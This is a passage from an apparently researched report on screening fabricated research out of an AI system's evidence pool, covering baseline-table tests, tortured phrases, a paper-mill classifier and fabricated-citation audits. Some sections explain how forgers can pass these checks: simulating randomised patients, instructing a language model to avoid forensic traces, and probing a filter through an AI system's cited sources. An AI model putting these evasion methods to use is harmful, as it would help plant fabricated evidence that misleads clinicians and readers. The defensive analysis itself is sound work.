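Their example is a study by Fujii and colleagues of a sedative in 24 dogs. For two of its groups, eight baseline measurements give an L² of 0.26, compared with an expected value of 8. The chance of a value this low is about 1 in 100,000 if the measurements are independent, 0.6% if every two measurements have a correlation of 0.9, and 14% if they are perfectly correlated. This calculation treats the reported averages as exact, but four of the eight pairs of averages match only to the precision reported. If rounding hid differences of typical size,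 the 1 in 100,000 chance would be closer to 1 in 1,000.

Trial reports rarely give the correlations, so a reader with only the table can't tell which figure is right. Proschan and Shaw conclude that nobody should infer fraud solely from a small L² calculated as if the variables were independent. They recommend assuming an unrealistically high correlation, such as 0.75 for every pair, and investigating further if the groups still look too alike. They would repeat the calculation with the real correlations once the investigation had revealed them.

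Rounding can also make honest trials look suspicious. Levayer, Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, consider a trial with 200 patients per group whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. If the journal prints average ages as whole numbers, the two groups' averages will match about 37% of the time, often enough to mislead a tester who ignores rounding. The paper's estimate of about 70% is too high because averages less than a year apart often round to different numbers.

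### 568 trials in a row

The method has mostly been used in a few medical fields or on authors already under suspicion. Klang and Olsson instead applied it to 568 randomised trials, on any subject, that PubMed had indexed between 1 and 18 February 2022. They counted a trial as extreme if its combined p-value put its groups among the 5% most alike or the 5% most different that chance would produce.

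| Analysis | Too alike | Too different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Variables treated as independent | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| After allowing for reporting errors | 6.3% | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| Correlation of 0.4 assumed | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| Correlation of 0.8 assumed | 1.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% |

The reporting errors in the third row come from confusing the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary, with the standard error, which is smaller by a factor of √n, or about seven in a group of 50. If an author labels a standard error as a standard deviation, the patients seem to vary far less than they do, and an ordinary difference between groups looks extreme. Klang and Olsson excused any trial whose result was no longer extreme when they assumed this mistake, but they did not check the trials individually.

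With a correlation of 0.8, the total is close to the expected 10%, but there are too few trials in the "too alike" column and still too many in the "too different" column, so the close total does not mean that correlation explains everything. At the "too different" end, 2.5% of trials fall in the most extreme thousandth, instead of the expected 0.1%. Klang and Olsson also think it unlikely that all the variables in a trial would correlate that strongly.

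Groups that are too alike are the classic sign of fabricated data, but the method found only a small excess of them. It flagged 45 trials as too alike, when chance alone would produce about 28, and 36 after the allowance for reporting errors. Even if every trial in the excess were fabricated, most of the flagged trials would be genuine. The groups were too alike in 11.4% of trials with more than seven baseline variables, compared with 4.7% of the others. Correlation between variables would produce that pattern, because its effect grows with the number of variables, but so could fabrication, which is easier to detect in a longer table.

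A normal result is also weak evidence that trials are genuine. Levayer and colleagues examined 167 trials from four spine journals, found a distribution close to the expected one, and concluded that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2025), in *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They found that 59% of the trials had five or fewer p-values, probably too few for a reliable verdict. In the two-group trials, it was 20–25% more common than expected for the groups to differ by only one or two in the number of patients with a given characteristic.

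Bolland and colleagues also point out that Stouffer's method hides some suspicious patterns by averaging. Ten independent p-values between 0.45 and 0.55 would occur by chance in only one in ten billion trials, but they combine to about 0.5, which looks normal. Bolland and colleagues consider fabrication perhaps the least likely explanation for an outlying trial, and argue that only an investigation can establish the cause.

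### An automated version

Barnett built software that finds the baseline table in an article, extracts its numbers and tests them. For each row it calculates a t-statistic, the difference between two groups divided by its standard error. In genuine tables these statistics have a known spread. A Bayesian model estimates the probability that a trial's spread is too narrow (under-dispersion, where the groups are too alike) or too wide (over-dispersion), and flags the trial if that probability exceeds 95%. Unlike Carlisle's method as researchers usually apply it, the model can use percentages as well as averages.

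In simulations of 500 trials per scenario, the model flagged 84.4% of over-dispersed tables but only 16.0% of under-dispersed ones. Barnett made the under-dispersed tables by copying half of one group's values into the other. Over-dispersion is easier to detect because one very large difference can reveal it, whereas a difference can't be smaller than zero. For unmanipulated tables, the false positive rate was 3% or less in nine of ten scenarios, and 11% when the variables were strongly correlated. A simpler test of whether the p-values were evenly spread flagged 95% of the under-dispersed tables, but also up to 44% of unmanipulated ones, depending on the kind of data.

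If one trial in 100 had a table with half its values copied, and the model wrongly flagged 1% of honest trials as too alike, about 14% of its "too alike" flags would be right. If the variables were strongly correlated, only about 3% of those flags would be right.

Of 2,245 published trials, the model flagged 18.3% for having groups that were too different and 3.6% for groups that were too alike. Many of the most extreme results came from errors in data extraction. In one table, the software read "15,170 (7,213)" as three numbers instead of two. The model also flagged a study that was not a randomised trial and had deliberately matched its groups by age and gender. Barnett concludes that screening every submission automatically would be difficult, and that the model is more useful for checking authors or trials already under suspicion.

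### What patient-level data revealed

A baseline table of ten averages may summarise a spreadsheet of thousands of values. Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined the 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He obtained spreadsheets for 153 trials and found false data in 67 of them (44%). He found false data in 6 (2%) of the 373 trials without spreadsheets.

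Carlisle searched the spreadsheets for repeated values and sequences, counted final digits, and recalculated the reported results. One spreadsheet had 536 rows, and he found its copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on it after the journal had published the trial. He also found that three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed, but only when he compared the files side by side.

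The 44% doesn't apply to trials in general, because the journal did not choose the 153 at random. Until March 2019 it requested data only when something looked suspicious, which produced 16 spreadsheets from 314 trials. It then began routinely requesting data for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most, including China, Egypt and India. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that it also requested data for every trial it had provisionally accepted. The other 137 spreadsheets came from this second period, so suspicion about individual trials can't explain most of the result.

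In Carlisle's figures for the second period, the gap between countries depends on the definition used. He found false data in 48 of 108 spreadsheets from the seven countries (44%) and in 12 of 29 from elsewhere (41%). But he judged 34 of the 108 and only one of the 29 to be "zombie" trials, meaning that their flaws would have justified retraction. The 29 were probably papers that editors had already provisionally accepted, so this is not a fair comparison between countries. Carlisle also knew where each trial came from, which he acknowledges may have influenced his judgement.

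"False data" includes incorrect calculations as well as invented data. Mo and colleagues describe the 26% of spreadsheets that Carlisle called zombies as containing fabricated data, but he also used "zombie" for cases of incompetence.

Of the 73 trials in the audit with false data, 61 had a combined baseline p-value above 0.01, so a test with that threshold would have missed 84% of them. It would have flagged 25 trials, 12 of which had false data. That proportion is probably inflated, because low p-values had prompted most of the early requests for spreadsheets, so Carlisle examined those trials more closely. Bramley and colleagues reviewed 209 trials from the second period and found that all 35 "problematic" ones had patient data available. A standard checklist for bias in trial design did not rate those 35 as worse than trials with milder integrity concerns.

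Journals can often get the data by asking. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that *Anaesthesia* received data for 59 of 68 submissions. For six trials, the request alone prompted authors to report their own errors. After publication, authors have less reason to cooperate. For *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a meta-analysis of a fertility treatment, reviewers identified 28 eligible reports but obtained patient data for seven.

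### Which AI evidence pools contain randomisation

Carlisle's method works only if the tester knows how genuine data should vary, which randomisation makes possible. Most web text has no equivalent to randomisation. If a product page says that customers who chose one mattress sleep better than those who chose another, the two groups may differ in age or income for many reasons, and nobody can say how large those differences should be.

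Clinical trial reports are the clearest exception, so an operator whose corpus contains full medical papers could run the test on them. An agent that reads only abstracts, like the one Sun and Guo studied, can't run it because abstracts rarely include baseline tables. Extracting the tables would also limit coverage, since Barnett's software got a usable table from only about a quarter of the articles it tried. The operator would do best to run the test once on whole papers, combine the results by author, and use them to decide which trials a person should check.

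A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a product, also involve a known random process. If a company assigns each of a million users by the equivalent of a coin toss, the size of each group should have a standard deviation of 500. A split of 502,000 to 498,000 is four standard deviations from even, which suggests a fault in the assignment or the counting. A split of exactly 500,000 each would occur less than 0.1% of the time, although the company might have rounded the numbers or deliberately balanced the groups. Public accounts of A/B tests seldom include a full baseline table, so readers may be able to check only the group sizes.

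Most AI benchmarks give every system the same questions, so there are no random groups to compare. The method could apply when evaluators randomly assign different questions to different systems, or randomly assign people to work with or without an AI tool. Question length or participants' experience should then differ between groups only by chance. The error rates above come from clinical trials and simulations of them, so they may not hold for A/B tests or benchmarks.

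### How simulated patients pass

A forger who understands the method can produce data that pass it. A short program can draw 200 imaginary patients from one population, assign them to two groups at random, and add the desired benefit to one group's outcomes. The baseline p-values then spread evenly because the program randomised the patients. The forger can also run a genuine trial and change only the outcomes. Levayer and colleagues note that this does not affect the baseline table. Copying a baseline table from a real trial would work too, unless someone compares the two papers. Mol, Bordewijk and colleagues began the investigation in *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* (2024) after a literature review found the same baseline and outcome tables in two supposedly separate trials.

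Simulated trials would pass Carlisle's test more often than published ones. About 10% of simulated trials would be extreme by Klang and Olsson's definition, compared with 26% of published trials. As with GRIM, deleting every flagged trial would therefore raise the proportion of forged trials in the pool.

Patient-level data are harder to forge because the invented patients' measurements must also relate to each other plausibly. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for fictional eye studies. Of 304 forensic tests, 103 (33.9%) detected signs of fabrication, such as clinic visits at weekends, repeated final digits, and almost no correlation between variables that should be related. The team then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding these signs and made 12 new datasets.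 Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) detected any signs of fabrication, and four datasets passed as authentic. If each test had a 5% false positive rate, genuine data would fail about 15 of the 304 tests.

The team did this in November 2024, and current models are much more capable. A forger can also start from real statistics. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three language models only summary statistics for 12 variables from hip-fracture patients, and each model generated 1,000 records. In one of these datasets, the means differed from the real ones by an average of less than 0.03 standard deviations. Resampling real patients from a public dataset would also preserve the correlations between variables.

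An operator who can't tell which trials are false can still measure how much an answer depends on a few trials. Carlisle suggests that people who combine studies could model a treatment's effect with a third of the studies removed at random. An AI system could repeat this many times and hedge if its conclusion often changed. This would help against a few influential forgeries, but not if one forger had written most of the trials on the question.

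## Recognising paper-mill writing: odd phrases and a trained classifier

Most abstracts and web pages lack the baseline tables and small-sample averages that Carlisle's method and GRIM need, but their wording can still reveal forgery. Paper mills produce manuscripts in bulk by copying text and reusing templates, and both can leave traces in the text.

### Counterfeit consciousness

A *tortured phrase* is a strange substitute for an established technical term. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) introduced the name in *Tortured phrases* after finding computer science papers that used "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Other papers used "irregular timberland" for random forest, "credulous Bayes" for naïve Bayes, and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise. In *Problematic Paper Screener*, Cabanac (2025) gives medical examples, such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer and "kidney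 disappointment" for kidney failure.

Paraphrasing software produces these phrases. Publishers check submissions for passages that match earlier papers, and someone who copies a passage can avoid a match by replacing its words with synonyms. The website Spinbot has done this automatically since at least 2011 and rewrites up to 10,000 characters at a time for free. It replaces words individually, even in the name of a statistical method such as "random forest". When Cabanac and colleagues entered the correct terms, Spinbot produced the tortured versions they had found in print.

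The software may not change the numbers. One paper in their collection had copied the abstract of a study that sorted Turkish tweets by industry. The copy changed "random forests" to "arbitrary timberland" and "football" to "soccer", but kept all five accuracy figures, from 63.68% to 89.97%. A tortured phrase is therefore evidence of copying, and the copied results may be real. If they are, the copy harms an evidence pool by making one study look like two. The test for reworded copies that Metales and colleagues used on news articles would probably catch it, because the numbers match.

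### The Problematic Paper Screener

The Problematic Paper Screener searches for tortured phrases in Dimensions, a database that indexes the full text of scientific papers, and lists the papers that contain them. People then read the flagged papers and post their findings on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. In October 2021, the screener had 276 phrases and had found 1,694 papers, according to *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022). Readers of flagged papers often notice new tortured phrases, which the team adds to the screener's queries. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) calls this process snowballing.

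By January 2025, the screener was searching 130 million papers every week and had found nearly 19,000 with at least five tortured phrases. Journals had retracted only about 2,900 of them (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*). An AI system that excluded only retracted papers would still accept the other five-sixths.

Software can help find new tortured phrases, but experts still have to check them. In *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024) used a language model to look for words that were unlikely in their context. Their best method found 87% of the tortured phrases in a test set, and 61% of the phrases it proposed were actually tortured.

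The best available check of the screener's errors is *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues. They compared the screener, which queries a database, with a new program that reads articles directly. The articles came from Hindawi, a publisher that paper mills had targeted heavily. Of the 200 results they have analysed, both programs found the listed phrases in 100. The new program missed the phrases in another 52, partly because it skips figures, tables and references. The remaining 48 were the screener's false positives, which they attribute to faulty queries and to how the database indexes special characters and figures. The 200 were the top results, not a random sample. The check also established only whether an article contained the phrases, which is easier than establishing whether a mill wrote it.

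These 48 errors are a share of the screener's results, but the screener flags a much smaller share of all sound papers. Even if all 19,000 papers with five or more phrases were sound, the false positive rate across 130 million papers would be about 0.015%. An operator could run a test with that error rate on a very large corpus.

The method works less well in fields without a fixed vocabulary. For the social sciences, Clausse, Badalova and their co-authors looked for abbreviations that didn't match their full names, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". In a repository of 87,233 documents, their software labelled 9,322 items as mismatches. Most of the 5,048 they had checked by hand were innocent, and the search turned up only five more problematic documents. Many of the false alarms were foreign institutions, such as France's National Centre for Scientific Research, which is abbreviated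 to CNRS after its French name. Social scientists also use both "civil war" and "internal war", so an unusual synonym isn't necessarily a tortured phrase.

The screener also flags pages that quote tortured phrases. Besançon (2025) expects it to flag his own essay, *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, which quotes many of them, and relies on the human check to clear it. A program that deleted every match would remove warnings about fake papers along with the fakes.

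### Odd English from honest authors

Besançon argues that non-native English speakers may write awkward sentences but usually know the technical terms of their field. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, accept that a small portion of tortured phrases may come from honest non-native writers. Requiring five different phrases in the same paper makes it less likely that these writers are wrongly flagged.

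General detectors of machine-written text don't have this protection. In their 2021 study, Cabanac and colleagues ran a detector built for GPT-2, an early language model, on abstracts from *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal with the most papers containing tortured phrases. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. They compared its fastest-accepted papers with several other groups of papers.

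| Abstracts | Number | Scored 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect journal, accepted within 30 days | 389 | 81% |
| Random articles from the same publisher | 139,236 | 3% |
| Reputable applied mathematics journals | 50 | 0% |
| The same mathematics abstracts, machine-translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Chinese journal, machine-translated into English | 50 | 36% |

Translation alone raised the share of mathematics abstracts with very high scores from 0% to 20%. The suspect journal still stands out, but a high score for a single abstract may only mean that an honest author used translation software.

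### A classifier trained on retracted papers

The screener catches only a small share of mill papers. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that journals published over 400,000 suspected mill papers in the past 20 years. The 19,000 papers with five or more tortured phrases are less than 5% of that number. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues trained a program to recognise mill papers by the general pattern of their text.

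Their examples came from Retraction Watch, a non-profit organisation that records retractions and the reasons for them. They found 2,202 retracted cancer papers with a "paper mill" tag and selected 2,202 presumably genuine papers as controls. They trained BERT, a relatively small language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts, on 70% of these papers, tuned it on 17.5% and tested it on 12.5%.

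BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the team split each title and abstract into sentences. During training, every sentence from a retracted paper was labelled as mill writing, even if an honest researcher might have written it. To score a new paper, the model estimates the probability that each sentence is mill writing and averages the results. An abstract with five sentences at 0.9 and three at 0.2 would score 0.64. The team set the threshold to keep false positives low.

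They also tested the model on papers that experts in image manipulation had listed as suspicious.

| Test set | Suspected mill papers flagged | Controls flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) | 91% |
| Image experts' lists | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) | 93% |

The 0.91 accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from the smaller test. Specificity was 95.6% on the Retraction Watch set and 99.1% on the experts' set.

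### From flags to an estimate of fake papers

The team then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. This isn't the share that came from mills, because the model misses some mill papers and flags some honest ones. If the error rates are known, a standard correction gives

share from mills = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

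The numerator subtracts the false positives expected if every paper were honest. The denominator is the difference between the rates at which the model flags mill papers and honest papers. The estimate is 6.7% using the error rates from the Retraction Watch test and 10.4% using those from the experts' test.

The next table shows how much specificity matters when sensitivity is 87%.

| Specificity | Estimated share from mills | Share of flags that are right |
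|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.3% | 91% |
| 98% | 9.3% | 82% |
| 96% | 7.1% | 62% |
| 95% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 93% | 3.6% | 32% |
| 92% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering specificity from 99% to 95% nearly halves the estimate. At 90%, honest papers alone would produce slightly more flags than the team found. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 99%, lowering sensitivity from 87% to 80% raises the estimate only from 10.3% to 11.2%.

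The Retraction Watch test doesn't measure specificity precisely enough for this calculation. With 12 errors in 275 controls, the true false positive rate could plausibly be between about 2.5% and 7.5%, which would move the estimated share of mill papers from 8.7% down to 3.0%. The published confidence interval of 9.83–9.90% covers only the share of papers flagged, so it is far narrower than the uncertainty about the number of mill papers. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 70% of flagged papers would be mill papers. They describe a flag as a reason for human checking, not a finding of fraud.

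### What the controls leave untested

All of these figures depend on the controls. The team wanted papers that were very unlikely to come from mills, so it didn't sample cancer research at random. A third of the training controls came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from four prestigious journals: *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*. Another 28% were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 5% came from Chinese institutions, and all of those had appeared in the same four journals.

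Most of the retracted papers, by contrast, came from China, and many were about genes, microRNAs and other subjects that suit laboratory templates. A model could separate the two groups fairly well by learning to recognise Chinese authors' English, a popular research topic or the polish of an elite journal. It would then wrongly flag honest papers from ordinary Chinese hospitals, and the tests would hardly show this because they included so few of them.

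The difference between the two tests suggests that this happens to some extent. The controls in the experts' set came only from Nordic institutions and the four elite journals, and the model wrongly flagged 0.9% of them. In the Retraction Watch set, about a third of the controls were Taiwanese or Chinese, and the model wrongly flagged 4.4% of all controls. If the rate for the other controls in that set was also 0.9%, the Taiwanese and Chinese papers account for about ten of the 12 errors, a false positive rate of about 12%. This estimate rests on very few errors, and other differences between the sets may explain part of the gap.

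Scancar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of language bias but find the model's errors somewhat reassuring. It had few false positives, and 90% of the mill papers it missed had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all papers in the validation sets. They argue that a model biased against Chinese authors wouldn't miss so many papers from China.

This comparison is misleading because half of the validation papers were controls, and missed mill papers should be compared only with other mill papers. If 5% of the controls were Chinese, as in the training data, about 89% of the mill papers must have been Chinese for the overall figure to be 47%. If so, the model missed Chinese and other mill papers at about the same rate. This doesn't show how often the model flags honest Chinese papers, which can only be measured with a large set of ordinary Chinese controls. The team suggests checking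 more, and more varied, Chinese papers in future work.

Better evidence that the model detects more than nationality comes from 873 papers in which earlier studies had found wrong or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines. The model flagged 72% of them without any information about these errors. That is twice the flagged share of Chinese cancer papers as a whole, so nationality alone wouldn't explain the result even if all 873 papers came from China. The comparison isn't perfect, since such errors are concentrated in the subjects that mills prefer. Journal prestige alone doesn't explain the flags either, because the model flagged about 12% of 2022 papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

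Other researchers have welcomed the study. The accompanying editorial, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *BMJ*, quotes, calls it timely and necessary.

The uncertainty about Chinese papers affects the overall estimate because they make up 19% of the cancer papers but 68% of those flagged. The model flagged 36% of Chinese papers and 2% of American ones, so its false positive rate on honest American papers can't be more than roughly 2%. The next table assumes a false positive rate of 1% outside China and a sensitivity of 87% everywhere.

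| False positive rate on honest Chinese papers | Estimated mill share in China | Estimated mill share worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 10.3% |
| 12% | 32% | 8.7% |
| 25% | 17% | 6.0% |

Even the last row implies a serious problem, but it would also mean that more than half of the flags on Chinese papers were wrong.

### After ChatGPT

The number of flagged cancer papers rose roughly exponentially until 2022, when it exceeded 15% of the year's output, and then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have acted against the mills, that mills may have used AI to change their templates, or that PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers. The first explanation is plausible because Wiley, after buying Hindawi, retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals. In the Hindawi comparison, the articles with tortured phrases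 were also concentrated in 2020–2022. But we can't tell from either decline whether mills are producing fewer papers or better-written ones.

Language models normally avoid tortured phrases because they choose each word from its context, so "random forest" stays intact when they reword the sentence around it. They can still produce tortured prose on request, as Besançon showed by having one replace every word of his abstract with a synonym. Careless users also leave new traces. Cabanac reports more than 70 papers containing text such as "Regenerate Response", a ChatGPT button label copied along with the answer. A simple search will find these papers, but a forger can delete the words in seconds.

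A mill can also ask a language model for a new abstract each time instead of changing the gene and the cancer in an old one. The classifier's 87% sensitivity may not hold for papers written this way, since the number of papers on the experts' lists peaked in 2019–2020, before ChatGPT. If specificity is 99% and the classifier flags 10% of papers, the share from mills is 10.5% at the measured sensitivity but 21% if sensitivity has fallen by half. A drop in flagged papers could therefore mean that the classifier is missing more fakes.

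An operator might look for AI writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) warned that paper mills would probably use language models to produce fake publications. But honest researchers now use them too. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 words across nearly 1.2 million papers. The use of these words had jumped since ChatGPT's release. They used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how common each word would be without AI.

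For example, they expected 33% of abstracts in December 2025 to contain the word "these", but 50% did. Their formula is the correction used above for the cancer papers, with the word as the test. The expected 33% is the false positive rate. They don't know the sensitivity, so they assume it is 100%, which gives the lowest possible estimate:

(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25

At least a quarter of the abstracts therefore had help from AI. Searching full papers for whole sets of words gave a much higher estimate, 89% by December 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues think Siler's 2026 estimate of 57% for 2025 is too low because Siler assumed that human and AI-assisted papers never use marker words at the same rate. They themselves assume that people's vocabulary would have kept following its earlier trend. Their estimate is too high if people are picking up these words from AI text, and too low if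 people are avoiding them.

Other kinds of writing show the same trend. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, used a commercial detector and found AI passages in nearly half of recent economics preprints on one major server, up from almost none in 2022. With a similar method, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found AI writing in 29% of the science and engineering dissertations filed in the United States in 2026. Fewer than 5% disclosed it.

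When honest use is this common, signs of AI writing are almost no help in detecting fabrication. Suppose 10% of papers come from mills, and signs of AI help appear in every mill paper and in 89% of all papers. A paper with those signs then has about an 11% chance of coming from a mill, up from 10%. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), a study of 69,209 health informatics papers, similarly concludes that AI-assisted writing isn't simply a marker of lower-quality research.

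Filtering out AI writing would also remove a much larger share of some countries' research than of others'. Holzwarth and colleagues' 2025 estimates of AI writing were 85% for papers from South Korea, 82% for those from China and 28% for those from the United Kingdom. Gross and colleagues also found more AI writing among students from non-English-speaking countries.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large preprint collections and found that complex language was becoming an unreliable indicator of scientific quality. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that rewriting texts with language models reduced the variation in their complexity by 21–50%. Honest and dishonest authors who use the same tools will therefore probably become harder to tell apart by style.

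### Filtering an evidence pool by style

These studies did not test the screener or the cancer classifier on an AI system's evidence pool, so the following recommendations are inferences. The list of tortured phrases is worth running on any corpus of scientific papers, because it rarely flags sound ones and many flagged papers are still in circulation. The operator should keep pages that quote the phrases, and have a person check matches in fields where the vocabulary varies. Ordinary web pages would need a different list, and machine-translated pages could cause many more false alarms.

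The classifier is riskier to use as a filter. If one document in 1,000 were manufactured and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, between 2% and 9% of its flags would be correct, depending on which test's specificity applied. The error rates would probably change, because the model was trained on cancer abstracts. Barnett's university reports that the team plans to extend it to other fields (QUT, 2026), and each will need its own examples of mill papers. Detectors that use style to find planted passages face the same difficulty when genuine pages vary widely.

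Deleting flagged documents could also distort an AI system's answers. The classifier flagged 22% of gastric cancer papers and 20% of liver cancer papers, and both diseases are common in China. A medical system that removed all these papers would lose much of the research from China, where many of the patients live, including an unknown number of honest studies. If developers filtered training text in the same way, the model would learn less from those studies, and nobody could restore them when a user asked a relevant question.

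A forger who can run the filter can rewrite a document until it passes. Scancar and colleagues keep their model and code private for this reason. Three journals are testing the tool on submissions, and they don't tell authors when it flags a paper. An operator can keep a filter private too, but a forger may still learn which documents get through by asking the AI system questions and checking which sources it cites. As with GRIM, a document that passes should not be treated as more credible.

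Flags are more reliable for a whole journal than for a single paper. The classifier flagged 67% of the cancer papers in *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*. With a sensitivity of 87%, the correction gives a mill share of 77% if the false positive rate is 1% and 69% if it is 25%. The estimate for all cancer papers falls to zero well before a 25% false positive rate, but this journal's estimate changes much less because false positives can account for only a small part of its high flagged share. An operator could use a result like this to decide which journals' papers to check against outside records before the system relies on them.

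## Checking claims against outside records: references, retractions and gene sequences

A reader can check a paper's citations against a bibliographic database to see whether the cited articles exist. Better writing doesn't help a forger pass this check, because the forger doesn't control the database. Retraction lists and genome databases allow similar checks.

### The Lancet audit

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues of the references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. The papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026 and came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full articles. They contained 125.6 million references. The team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed index, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate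 of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a team identified fabricated references. Software retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and scored how closely the record's text matched the reference. Filters then removed harmless mismatches, such as shortened titles and mistyped numbers. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classified a reference as a real work with the wrong identifier if any of these listed its title, and as fabricated if none did.

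They checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, about one in every 24,000, across 2,810 papers. The method's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 are probably false alarms, a false positive rate of about four in a million. They didn't estimate how many fabricated references the method missed.

The rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277.

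The audit could detect an invented reference only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a case this method would miss, a materials science paper with nine apparently invented references whose identifiers lead nowhere.

### Counting the excess instead

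Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references by title, ignoring identifiers. The references came from papers on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central. The first search matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched, and reading the titles again cut that to 1.54%. They looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar.

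Many unmatched references are real works that the databases don't list, or titles that the software misread, so the team didn't call any particular reference fabricated. They measured the unmatched share before ChatGPT's release, treated it as the normal error rate, and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025.

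Both teams studied PubMed Central, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz's rate for late 2025 works out at roughly 0.013% of the references checked, compared with Zhao's 0.27%. References without identifiers make up 23% of the total. They could explain most of the gap if about 1.2% of them were invented, which is plausible. But Zhao's excess would also reflect any other change since 2022 that made real references harder to match. An operator could use Topaz's method to find individual bad references and Zhao's to estimate the base rate.

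Ready-made checkers are much less precise than the *Lancet* system. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 that were invented or otherwise faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references flagged | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
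| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones. If 0.27% of references were invented, only about one in 200 of RefChecker's flags would be right. Many errors arise when the tools extract references from PDFs, so an operator should start from structured reference lists where publishers provide them. Manual checking also removes many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates as hallucinated.

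### Careless authors and dishonest ones

A language model can produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, complete with a real researcher's name, a suitable title and a recent date. An author who pastes it in without looking it up has been careless, but may have reported a real experiment accurately. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many were probably honest mistakes.

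Zhao and colleagues' results also point to carelessness. Invented references were spread thinly over many papers, and were more common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference, each read by three to five reviewers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

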